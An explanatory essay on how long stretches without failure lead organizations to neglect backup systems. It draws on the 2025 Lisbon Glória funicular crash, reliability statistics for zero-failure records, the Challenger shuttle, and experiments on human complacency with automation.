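# How long periods without failure lead organizations to neglect their backups

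## What a fallback is and how it can fail unnoticed

A fallback is whatever takes over when the system that normally does a job stops doing it. Hospitals keep diesel generators for power cuts, airline pilots learn to fly by hand in case the autopilot disconnects, and many shops keep a pad of paper receipts in case the card terminal goes down. Fallbacks sit idle nearly all the time, and a broken one usually looks exactly like a working one until somebody uses it. When a fallback goes unused for years, organizations often conclude that they can do without it or assume that it still works. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have explained this by saying that people grow complacent, misjudge rare events, forget old disasters, or get used to small departures from the rules.

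A car and its spare wheel are enough to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary system | The equipment, software or process that does the work in normal times | The four wheels on the road |
| Fallback, or backup | Whatever should take over when the primary system fails: standby equipment, a manual procedure, or people with the skill | The spare wheel, the jack, and a driver who can change a wheel |
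| Demand | An occasion on which people actually need the fallback | A puncture |
| Failure-free period | A stretch of time in which the primary system causes no demand on the fallback | Six years without a puncture |
| Hidden failure | A fault in a fallback that nobody notices until someone tests or needs it | The spare has lost its air |
| Live test | Deliberately running the fallback, or switching off the primary system, to see whether the fallback works | Fitting the spare at home one Saturday and driving round the block |

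A failure-free period in this sense can include many other problems. The engine may have broken down twice in those six years, but nobody needed the spare because no tyre went flat. A live test is also more than an inspection. Pressing a thumb into the spare shows that it holds some air, but not that the jack fits under the car or that the driver can loosen the wheel nuts.

### Why the fault stays hidden

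People notice quickly when a primary system fails, even if nobody is assigned to monitor it, because they need its output throughout the day. If a card terminal stops working, the next customer cannot pay by card, so the cashier learns of the fault within a minute and is under immediate pressure to get it repaired.

A shop uses its receipt pad only when the terminal is down, so on an ordinary day nothing at the till shows whether the pad is still there or was thrown out months ago. This remains true however many ordinary days pass, while the chance that something has gone wrong with the pad keeps growing. The staff will find out only when they run a live test or need the pad, and the second is worse because the terminal is already down.

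Monitoring helps in part. A lamp on a standby battery can show the battery's charge, for example, but not any fault the sensor doesn't measure. Some fallbacks share parts with the primary system, so those parts are used every day. This can be falsely reassuring, because a part may do its everyday job well but be unable to do what an emergency requires.

### What decays in an idle fallback

Backup equipment is the obvious example of a fallback that can fail unnoticed. Batteries lose charge, rubber seals harden, fuel goes stale, and someone borrows a part and does not return it.

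The loss of human skill is harder to notice. A nurse who once ran a ward on paper charts may remember being able to do it after she has lost the ability. People also leave, and a staff list with every post filled doesn't show whether their successors have ever done the work by hand.

A written procedure can become out of date when the workplace changes and nobody updates the text. It may list equipment in a cupboard that no longer exists, or the phone extension of someone who has retired.

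A mismatch between the fallback and the primary system is the hardest problem to notice, because the fallback itself may not have changed. A generator that powered a whole building in 2010 may start on the first try in 2026 and still cut out, because the building has since added a server room and electric heating. An engineer who inspects the generator will find it in good order, so only a test under the building's current load will expose the problem.

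These losses can mask one another for a while. If a technician knows that step six of the manual is wrong, the outdated manual does no harm until she moves to another job. Some losses also take longer to repair than others. A company can buy a battery in an afternoon, but rebuilding a lost skill may take months of practice under someone who still has it.

A fallback may also have been inadequate from the start, rather than having decayed. Such a flaw stays hidden for the same reason that decay does, and the same live test would reveal it.

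### The Glória funicular, Lisbon, 2025

On 3 September 2025 a car of the Glória funicular, a cable-linked street railway on a steep hill in central Lisbon, ran away downhill, derailed and hit a building. Sixteen people died. Carris, the city's public transport company, has run the line since 1926. Portugal's air and rail accident investigation office (GPIAAF) published the fullest account of the mechanics, *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), three days after the accident, and a preliminary report in October 2025.

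The Glória line is 276 metres long and climbs at an average of 18 per cent. Two cars, each weighing about 14 tonnes empty, hang on the two ends of one cable, which runs in a slot under the street and round a large wheel at the top. When one car goes down the other comes up, and their weights cancel. Most funiculars have a motor that drives the top wheel, but the Glória had electric motors in the cars instead. The motors had to overcome only friction and any difference in passenger weight.

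The published figures allow a rough estimate of the force the cable balanced. A car on a slope pulls downhill with its weight multiplied by the sine of the slope's angle, here about 0.177, so an empty 14-tonne car pulls with the weight of roughly 2.5 tonnes. With the cable intact, the other car cancels that pull except for the difference in passenger weight. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*, a summary of the preliminary report, puts 27 people in the upper car and 33 in the lower one. At 70 kilograms each, the six extra people make a net pull of about 75 kilograms. Even a full load of 42 passengers against an empty car makes only about half a tonne. A car that has lost its cable therefore needs about five times the holding force of the worst ordinary imbalance, and more if it is already moving and has to be slowed.

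Each car had an air brake and a hand brake. The air brake pressed eight shoes against the steel profiles that line the cable slot, and it was used for both ordinary and emergency stops. The hand brake pushed a friction block against each wheel. If the cable broke, two mechanisms should have automatically applied the air brake at full force. One was in the fitting that attaches the cable to the car and was triggered by the loss of tension there. The other was a device at the top wheel that sensed when the cable no longer carried a load and cut the electric power to the cars, which applied the air brake.

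The cars had moved about six metres when the cable gave way at its fastening in the upper car, at a point nobody could see without taking the fitting apart. The lower car rolled back about ten metres and stopped partly beyond the end of the track. The upper car gathered speed. Its brakeman immediately applied the air brake and the hand brake, but they did not slow it, and after about 170 metres it left the rails on a bend. The first collision came about 20 seconds after the cars began to move. The preliminary report estimated the speed at 41 to 49 kilometres per hour, lower than the September note's figure of about 60.

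According to GPIAAF, the brakes as they then were could not stop moving cars unless the cable balanced the cars' empty weights, so they were no backup if the cable failed. The power cut at the top wheel had worked as designed. The investigators had not yet been able to check the trigger in the cable fitting, but they held that their conclusion did not depend on whether it had worked, because the brakeman had applied both brakes himself.

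Press accounts of the October report differ somewhat from this description. Gil Pires and Fisayo-Bambi (2025), in *Fatal Lisbon funicular crash linked to faulty cable and maintenance failures*, write that the power cut disabled the air brake, which is the reverse of the design GPIAAF had described. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* says that the emergency brake did not function properly. The final report should clarify whether the air brake came on fully but was too weak, or came on only in part, but in either case no brake on the car could hold it on the hill.

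The air brake was the cars' main brake for ordinary stops, and they had made 53 trips that day. But in normal service the cable was attached at every stop. Those stops were good evidence that the brake could halt two balanced cars, but they gave no evidence about whether it could halt a loose one.

The BBC says the preliminary report found that the emergency brake was "never tested in advance". Portugal Resident, citing the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*, says more cautiously that no one seems able to remember a test. Neither mentions a date, a stopping distance or any other evidence of a test.

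In September GPIAAF found the maintenance plan up to date and noted that the visual check on the morning of the accident had found nothing wrong with the cable or the brakes. By October, The Portugal News (2025) reports, the investigators had evidence that workers had not carried out that day's checks in the period entered on the log sheet, and that the maintenance records did not match the work actually done. For the brake this matters less than it might seem, because even a careful visual check every morning could have confirmed only that the brake shoes were in good condition, and not whether they would hold 14 tonnes.

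The October findings document some of the kinds of decay described above. The Portugal News reports that the maintenance procedures Carris had drawn up had gone many years without an update, and that the contractor's five technicians had learned the work from colleagues, without theoretical training or courses on the equipment. Gil Pires and Fisayo-Bambi add that the investigators found five places where the maintenance programme relied on "non-existent, inapplicable or outdated standards". These findings concern the upkeep of the funicular as a whole, not the emergency brake in particular. They leave open whether the brակes suited the installation. The installation in its present form dates from 1914 and has undergone various alterations since, and GPIAAF plans to examine the original design, the later changes and the assumptions behind the safety systems. The brakes may once have been able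 to hold a loose car and lost that ability through some alteration, or they may never have had it.

The cable that broke was of a type Carris had used since 2022. RTP's *Relatório aponta falhas da Carris na aquisição e manutenção do cabo* (2025) reports the finding that this type was not certified for carrying people and was unsuitable for the line. But identical cables had run on the Glória for 601 days without incident, while this one broke on day 337. GPIAAF therefore declined to say whether the wrong choice of cable had played any part in the break, and held that other factors must have contributed. Those 601 days provide some evidence about the cable, which was in use throughout, but none about the emergency brake, which was never needed because the cable never broke in that time.

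In November 2026, RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reported that external auditors had confirmed non-conforming cables on the Glória and three other Lisbon lifts. The audit is separate from the accident investigation and doesn't change what is known about the brakes. The investigation's findings are provisional until GPIAAF publishes its final report. That report was due in September 2026 but is now likely to appear by the end of March 2027, according to Lusa's *Prosecutor's Lisbon funicular crash report awaits test, expert reports* (2026), and the public prosecutor expects to finish a separate inquiry by the same date.

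Before its final report, GPIAAF said that Lisbon's other funiculars should stay shut until inspectors had confirmed brakes "capable of immobilizing the cabins in the event of a cable break", as quoted in CTV News' *Crashed Lisbon funicular had faulty cable*. A live test of a funicular brake can be quite modest. In March 2026 inspectors ran three trials at Nazaré, a seaside town north of Lisbon, with the cars moving at one metre per second, a slow walking pace. According to Engenharia e Segurança de Equipamentos' *Registos da visita realizada em 2026-03-26* (2026), the cars' mechanical brake gripped the rails and stopped them in about 1.72 seconds each time. On the same sheet, the inspectors wrote "not tested" beside a simulated failure of the motor's electric braking, which is also useful because it lets readers know that this question is still open.

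The record does not show why nobody had run such a test on the Glória. Carris may have trusted the cable. Its engineers may have thought it too dangerous to let a 14-tonne car loose on a public street, or knowledge of what the brake could do may have been lost during the 20 or more years in which contractors did the maintenance. Outside pressure was also weak. GPIAAF found that the line was outside the national transport regulator's remit, and it could not at first establish which public body, if any, had a duty to supervise it. Carris chose on its own initiative to have an accredited inspector at the overhauls every four years. The Glória is a well-documented case of an untested fallback, but nobody has yet shown whether years without a cable break caused the neglect.

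The general claim that quiet periods cause this kind of neglect needs evidence from well beyond Lisbon. When a fallback isn't needed for a long time, people get no evidence of whether it works. They also stop feeling a need for it, so money and attention go elsewhere, and they lose the practice that keeps the equipment and their own skills in working order.

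## What a record without failures proves

Years without a failure are evidence about the system that kept running. Simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is, and why those years usually provide none about the backup.

### Estimating a risk after no failures

Suppose a machine has run n times without failing, and each run had the same unknown chance p of failure, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck, so a long clean run is a reason to rule out large values of p. Statisticians commonly rule out every value that would make the clean run less than a one-in-twenty event. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

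p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for series of more than 30 cases, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent. A rate of 2 per cent is still quite possible, since about 13 per cent of surgeons with that rate would have no deaths in their first 100 operations.

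The bound is the highest risk that is plausible given the record. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, is one way to get a best guess. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing the record, then weighted each value by how probable it makes the observed record. After n successes and no failures, the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). With f failures in n runs, it is (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is the failure rate after adding one success and one failure to the record.

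| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Laplace's rule suits someone who knows only that the machine can work and can fail. Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

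Engineers nearly always know something about a machine before its first run, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge in the calculation. One reason is that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 24 successes, Laplace's assumption gives a chance of failure on the next run of nearly 4 per cent, while another standard choice, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 2 per cent.

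*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that using a cautious upper bound in a later decision can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two generators, one that started on all 30 trials and one that failed on 2 of 40. A planner who uses the rule of three for the first (10 per cent) and the plain failure rate for the second (5 per cent) will buy the one with the worse record. Laplace's rule, used for both, gives about 3 per cent and 7 per cent. The paper says that mixing methods this way is a source of incoherent comparisons, and that the pessimism compounds when people multiply bounds together.

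### The shuttle's 24 flights

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before it without losing a vehicle. For a record of 24 flights without a loss, the upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight is about 12 per cent, and Laplace's estimate is about 4 per cent, or one loss in 26 flights.

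People inside NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

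The flight record could hardly settle the disagreement. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 0.786. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.99999^24, or about 0.9998. The record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under management's figure. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have given management's a probability of 56 per cent after the 24th.

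Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past success to Russian roulette, where one safe shot is little comfort for the next. A single harmless pull of the trigger favours an empty six-chamber revolver over one with a single round by a factor of 1.2. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were only slightly stronger evidence for management's estimate that the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100. It would have taken 299 safe flights, or about 30 years at ten launches a year, to favour management's estimate by 20 to 1. A single loss is a thousand times more likely at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 100,000, so Challenger far outweighed the 24 successes.

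The record of earlier rockets was better evidence than the flight count. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and believed that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

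If an analyst gives this older experience the weight of one failure in 50 launches and adds the 48 boosters that had worked on the 24 shuttle flights, the result is one failure in 98, or roughly 1 per cent per booster and 2 per cent per flight. The weight is a matter of judgement, but no reasonable choice gives a figure close to 1 in 100,000. Feynman's own estimate for the whole vehicle was "of the order of a percent". By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

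### When conditions change

All these formulas assume that p stays the same from one run to the next. If conditions change, the earlier runs are evidence about a different risk. Challenger launched in colder weather than any shuttle before it, and the cold affected the rubber seals in its boosters. The 24 earlier flights were therefore the wrong number to put into the formula for that launch.

Feynman found another example in the main engines. NASA had flown them mostly at 104 per cent of their rated power and planned to use 109 per cent for heavier payloads. Engineers supposed from data on the blade material that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting, and they converted running times between the two settings accordingly. This was better than ignoring the difference, but nobody had studied how uncertain the conversion was.

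The count also depends on what people call a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as one. Defenders of the shuttle's engine rules counted only a blade that had broken right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They also cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Anyone who relies on a clean record therefore needs to know how many runs it includes and which ones.

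### Why quiet years are no evidence about the fallback

During a failure-free period the fallback is never used, so the record looks the same whether the fallback works or not. The record therefore multiplies the odds that the fallback works by exactly 1, which makes it even weaker evidence than the shuttle's record, where the factor was 1.27. Because the fallback has had no trials, n is zero, the upper bound on its probability of failure is 100 per cent, and Laplace's estimate is one half, the same as before any observations.

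On the space shuttle, for example, four identical computers ran the flight and checked one another's results. A fifth, loaded only with the programs for ascent and descent, could control the descent if more than two of the four failed. Each time the main computers worked properly through landing, NASA added a successful flight to its record without testing the fifth computer in control.

Evidence about a fallback has to come from somewhere else, such as a live test or the record of similar equipment.

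### The chance that an idle fallback is dead

Reliability engineers have standard formulas for equipment on standby. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for a course at MIT, derives them from the assumption that a working item has the same small chance of breaking in every hour, whatever its age. Call this failure rate λ. During a short time dt, a fraction λ dt of the items still working will break, so the fraction S that still works obeys dS/dt = −λS. Starting from S = 1, this gives S = e^(−λt). The chance that a fallback is dead after a time t without a test is therefore

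1 − e^(−λt).

While λt is small, this is close to λt. Suppose someone tests the fallback at regular intervals of length T and immediately repairs any fault. The chance that it has failed rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so it averages about λT/2. Engineers call this average the unavailability.

In Golay's example, a component breaks on average once in 10,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours, so its unavailability is 5 per cent. If each test puts the component out of service for 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair, unavailability rises to about 7 per cent. A further 2 per cent chance of a fault that the test does not check for brings it to nearly 9 per cent.

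Testing too often can therefore make a fallback less available. If d is the average time out of service per test, including repairs, the best interval between tests is √(2d/λ), which in this example is about 716 hours, or a month. Tests can also wear parts out, use up fuel or leave a valve in the wrong position. Golay considers human error during tests and repairs typically the most important contributor to unavailability.

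### A better primary system with a neglected fallback

A fallback with a failure rate of λ = 0.05 a year lasts 20 years on average. If we assume for simplicity that tests take no time and find every fault, a fallback tested every year is broken about 2.5 per cent of the time. After 20 years without a test, the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent.

A total failure happens when the primary system fails while the fallback is dead, so the rate of total failures is the primary's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the fallback is dead. The table compares an ordinary primary system, which fails once in 10 years, with a better one that fails once in 100 years.

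| Primary system | Fallback | Chance that fallback is dead | Rate of total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tested every year | 2.5% | Once in 400 years |
| Ordinary | Untested for 20 years | 63% | Once in 16 years |
| Better | Tested every year | 2.5% | Once in 4,000 years |
| Better | Untested for 20 years | 63% | Once in 158 years |

An organization that buys the better system and stops testing its fallback moves from the top row to the bottom one. Its primary system is now ten times as reliable, but by year 20 total failures happen about two and a half times as often as before.

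The new arrangement is safer than the old at first, while the fallback is still in good order. Its rate of total failure overtakes the old one after just under six years. If managers review the change after ten years, they will find that it has reduced the expected number of total failures so far from 0.025 to 0.021, even if they know every rate exactly. Over 20 years, the expected number is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 under the old arrangement. Managers are unlikely to learn this from experience, because a system that fails once a century on average has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without needing the fallback.

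Scheduled tests matter less when demands are common, because each demand also tests the fallback. If an organization never runs scheduled tests but repairs the fallback whenever a demand exposes a fault, the share of demands that find it broken is λ/(λ + μ), where λ is the rate at which the fallback develops faults and μ is the rate of demands. That share is one third with the ordinary primary system and five sixths with the better one. Total failures then occur about once in 30 years with the ordinary system and once in 120 years with the better one. Making the primary system ten times as reliable makes total failures only four times as rare, because it also removes most of the demands that would have revealed a fault.

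The value of λ here is invented, but the comparison still holds if that value changes a lot. If the fallback lasts 100 years on average, moving from the top row to the bottom one still makes total failures more frequent, from once in 2,000 years to about once in 550. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification, since rubber seals may last well for years and then fail in quick succession.

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the primary system and the fallback fail independently. Often they don't. For example, a flood can disable both the mains switchgear and the generator if they are in the same basement. *The Unavailability of Systems Under Periodic Test and Maintenance* (Apostolakis and Chu, 1980) includes such common causes, along with human error, in its analysis of safety systems at nuclear power plants. Where a common cause exists, total failures will be more frequent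 than the table shows, even with regular tests.

### Whether success makes the next success more likely

This section has so far treated the primary system's chance of failure as fixed. In practice, people respond to good results in ways that can change it. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, distinguished three theories, in which a success leaves the chance of another success unchanged, raises it or lowers it.

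The theory that the chance of failure doesn't change is right when the machine stays the same and people treat it the same way whatever the results. Roulette wheels and sealed components that nobody adjusts are examples. An observer who doesn't know the chance can still improve their estimate and become more confident with each success, as in Laplace's rule, but this doesn't make the machine more reliable.

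Success makes further success more likely when people learn from each run and use what they learn. Crews get better with practice, and engineers find weak parts and replace them. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. But the engineers reduced failures by studying earlier failures and cracks, so the drop is better evidence of learning from problems than from success.

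Success lowers the chance of further success when people respond to it by cutting back. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, and each success strengthens the case for trimming a margin that turned out not to be needed. For example, Feynman admired the shuttle's software work, where the checks were elaborate and unexpected errors had turned up only about six times. But managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even small changes to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

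A clean record can be badly misleading. Suppose a programme starts with a 1 per cent chance of failure per flight, and after each success its managers trim safeguards enough to raise that chance by a tenth of its current value. About 40 per cent of such programmes would complete 24 flights without a failure. The real chance of failure on the 25th flight would then be nearly 10 per cent, while Laplace's estimate would have fallen to 4 per cent.

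Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs. Challenger fits that description, but it became famous because of a disaster, so it cannot show how often organizations trim a margin and stop in time. Some margins are larger than necessary, and trimming them does little harm.

When a primary system performs well, engineers may keep improving it while managers, encouraged by the same results, cut the hours set aside for testing the fallback. The savings appear in the next budget, but the added risk may not become apparent until the primary system fails.

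## Complacency: what the word means and what experiments show

Investigators often call people complacent after an accident, when it is easy to see which check would have prevented it. To be useful before an accident, the word needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether one happens. Complacency here means doing less checking or preparation, after a run of good outcomes, than the actual risk requires. To measure it, a researcher has to count the checks people make, work out how many the risk requires, and find out whether the shortfall grew as the good outcomes accumulated.

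The number of checks a risk calls for should be judged by what people could have known at the time. For the component in Golay's example, which breaks about once in 10,000 hours, the best interval between tests was about a month. Suppose a plant's operators test such a component every month for a year, find nothing wrong, and then let the interval slip to six months. The component had about a 42 per cent chance of getting through that year without failing, so a clean year is hardly a reason to revise the failure rate. The operators are now complacent, even if the component works perfectly for the next decade.

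### Telling complacency from other problems

If a waterworks operator overseeing several automatic systems fails to notice that the chlorine doser has stopped, complacency is only one possible explanation.

Her trust in the doser may have been justified. If the waterworks had calculated that someone should check the doser every hour, and it stopped just after her hourly check, she had checked often enough and was unlucky. A colleague who checks only once a shift would be complacent even on nights when the doser runs perfectly.

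She may have been overloaded by alarms elsewhere in the plant. The waterworks could compare equally busy nights, some soon after a doser fault and some after a year without one. If operators check too little on all of these nights, workload is the cause. If they check less after a year without a fault, complacency is the better explanation.

Boredom also reduces checking, but it sets in during a long uneventful watch regardless of the machine's past record. If a fresh colleague who knows that record neglects the doser from his first hour, boredom can't be the reason. Eye movements may eventually help to distinguish such states. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* treats withdrawing from a task and becoming less alert as separate states.

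Finally, she may have noticed the stoppage at once but forgotten how to dose the water by hand. The waterworks can test for this by switching the doser off at an announced time and watching her take over. If she fails then, the problem is her skill rather than her monitoring. Her employer may still have been complacent about preparation if it cancelled her practice sessions because the doser had never failed.

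### The first experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that relying on automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

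The experimenters varied the automated routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes with the routine, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting its failures than the variable-reliability group.

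In a second experiment, the participants only had to monitor the systems. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Workload alone cannot explain the difference between the two conditions in the first experiment, because both involved the same tasks. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, since people did best when they only had to monitor, which was presumably the dullest arrangement. That result also shows that people had the skill to spot the failures. However, the experiment had no standard for how often participants should have looked, so it could not establish that those with constant reliability monitored too little.

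The comparison also differs slightly from the usual idea of complacency. It mainly contrasted steady performance with changing performance, and some of the people in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor, so steady performance did not always mean a long run of successes.

### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman returned to the subject with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that explained complacency in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's limited attention. Neglecting the manual tasks causes visible problems at once, while the automated task usually goes on as before, so the person attends to the manual work. Each time this does no harm, the person has a little more reason to do it again. The review found complacency among experts as well as novices,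 and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

The kind of failure also affects whether people notice it. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under a high workload. A false alarm draws attention, but when the automation misses something, the display looks the same as when nothing is wrong.

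Evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but they describe the findings as mixed.

### The first failure after a reliable run

In laboratory experiments, the first time automation fails after a long reliable run is the closest equivalent to an organization suddenly needing a backup it has neglected. Someone who has seen the automation fail knows that it can, so later failures are less surprising. Averaging results over many failures can therefore make people look better prepared than they were for the first one.

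The lesson may also be short-lived. In a driving experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?*, people's trust in the automation fell significantly after its first failure. The automation then failed a second time, and ten seconds after that failure ended, trust was already rising again. The groups had only 20 drivers each, and the trust ratings do not prove that monitoring declined again, because a driver can recover trust in a machine and still watch it more closely than before.

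### When the machine does more of the work

A related group of experiments varies the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine performs. At the low end a machine might highlight two aircraft whose paths cross, and at the high end it might change one aircraft's altitude without human approval. The hypothesis is that more automation improves results while it works but worsens them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

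In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. For each experiment, the analysis ranked the conditions by level of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average score was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand.

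Only nine of the 18 experiments measured that takeover, and five of the nine found that people did worse after more automation. The pattern was much stronger in experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose what to do. The scores in those experiments were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for takeover, though the second figure comes from a handful of experiments at most. This may be because people who still choose each action keep track of the situation, and so have less to catch up on when the machine stops.

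This evidence is relevant when people are the backup, but it doesn't directly show complacency. The experiments varied how much the machine did, not how long it had gone without failing. People may also have performed poorly when they took over because they had lost track of the situation, even if they had checked as often as they should have.

A newer experiment shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and for the other half it resolved conflicts itself. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed six.

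Students with the more active automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they resolved about as many as the other group. This supports part of the lumberjack effect. A 12-second delay could be fatal on a runway but trivial for an office switching to paper forms.

The students also rated their trust, fatigue and workload every three minutes. If growing trust leads to neglect, people should do worse after their trust has risen. An earlier experiment by the same group had found this, with responses almost ten seconds slower for each extra point of trust on a ten-point scale. The new experiment did not replicate that result. Across both groups, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, and less likely when their workload or fatigue was above their own average.

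High trust is therefore a poor measure of complacency. A student may trust the automation more because she has learned which conflicts it tends to miss and so knows where to look. The results also suggest that overload can cause missed failures, and an investigator could easily mistake overload for complacency.

### Does the effect hold outside the laboratory?

Most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple ones. They also ran their own test with professional crews in a realistic nuclear plant scenario. A computerized system helped the crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers varied how much of the work the computer did. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure,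 and by the researchers' measure it improved the crews' awareness of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed while the computerized system kept working, so it is no surprise that crews with more help from the system coped at least as well. They add that the awareness measure asked which readings were important, not what they currently were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch as automation increased. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

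Much of this dispute is about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined the term unclearly, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. The distinction matters for backups because staff who can handle a broken valve with the computer's help may be unable to do so when the computer is down, and only the second case shows whether they are an adequate backup for it.

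### Is complacency only a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticize complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like an explanation but only replaces one label with another. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. No observation could prove such an account wrong. They also warn that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover.

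This objection is right about many accident reports. It is weaker against the 1993 experiment, because the experimenters set the automation's reliability themselves and could have found no effect, as they did when monitoring was the only task. Researchers can also count how often people look at a display before anything fails, which measures monitoring without depending on whether they later miss a fault.

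*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes one attempt to supply the missing mechanism, a computer model built from simple connected units, like a neural network. It reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of variable reliability, more complex tasks and periodically handing control back to the operator. The model may fit known results and still be wrong about how people work, but it makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

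Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki concluded in 2000 that a missed fault is no evidence of complacency, because an operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, and even the best schedule of looking will miss some faults. Suppose a fault shows on a dial for ten seconds and then clears, and the operator's other duties mean she should check the dial every 30 seconds. She will catch only about a third of such faults even if she follows that schedule exactly. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best schedule first and then show that the operator looked less often than that.

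*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best division was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people whose automation stayed highly reliable had divided their attention less efficiently than the other participants. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas they should have become less efficient if the automation's good record had been making them careless.

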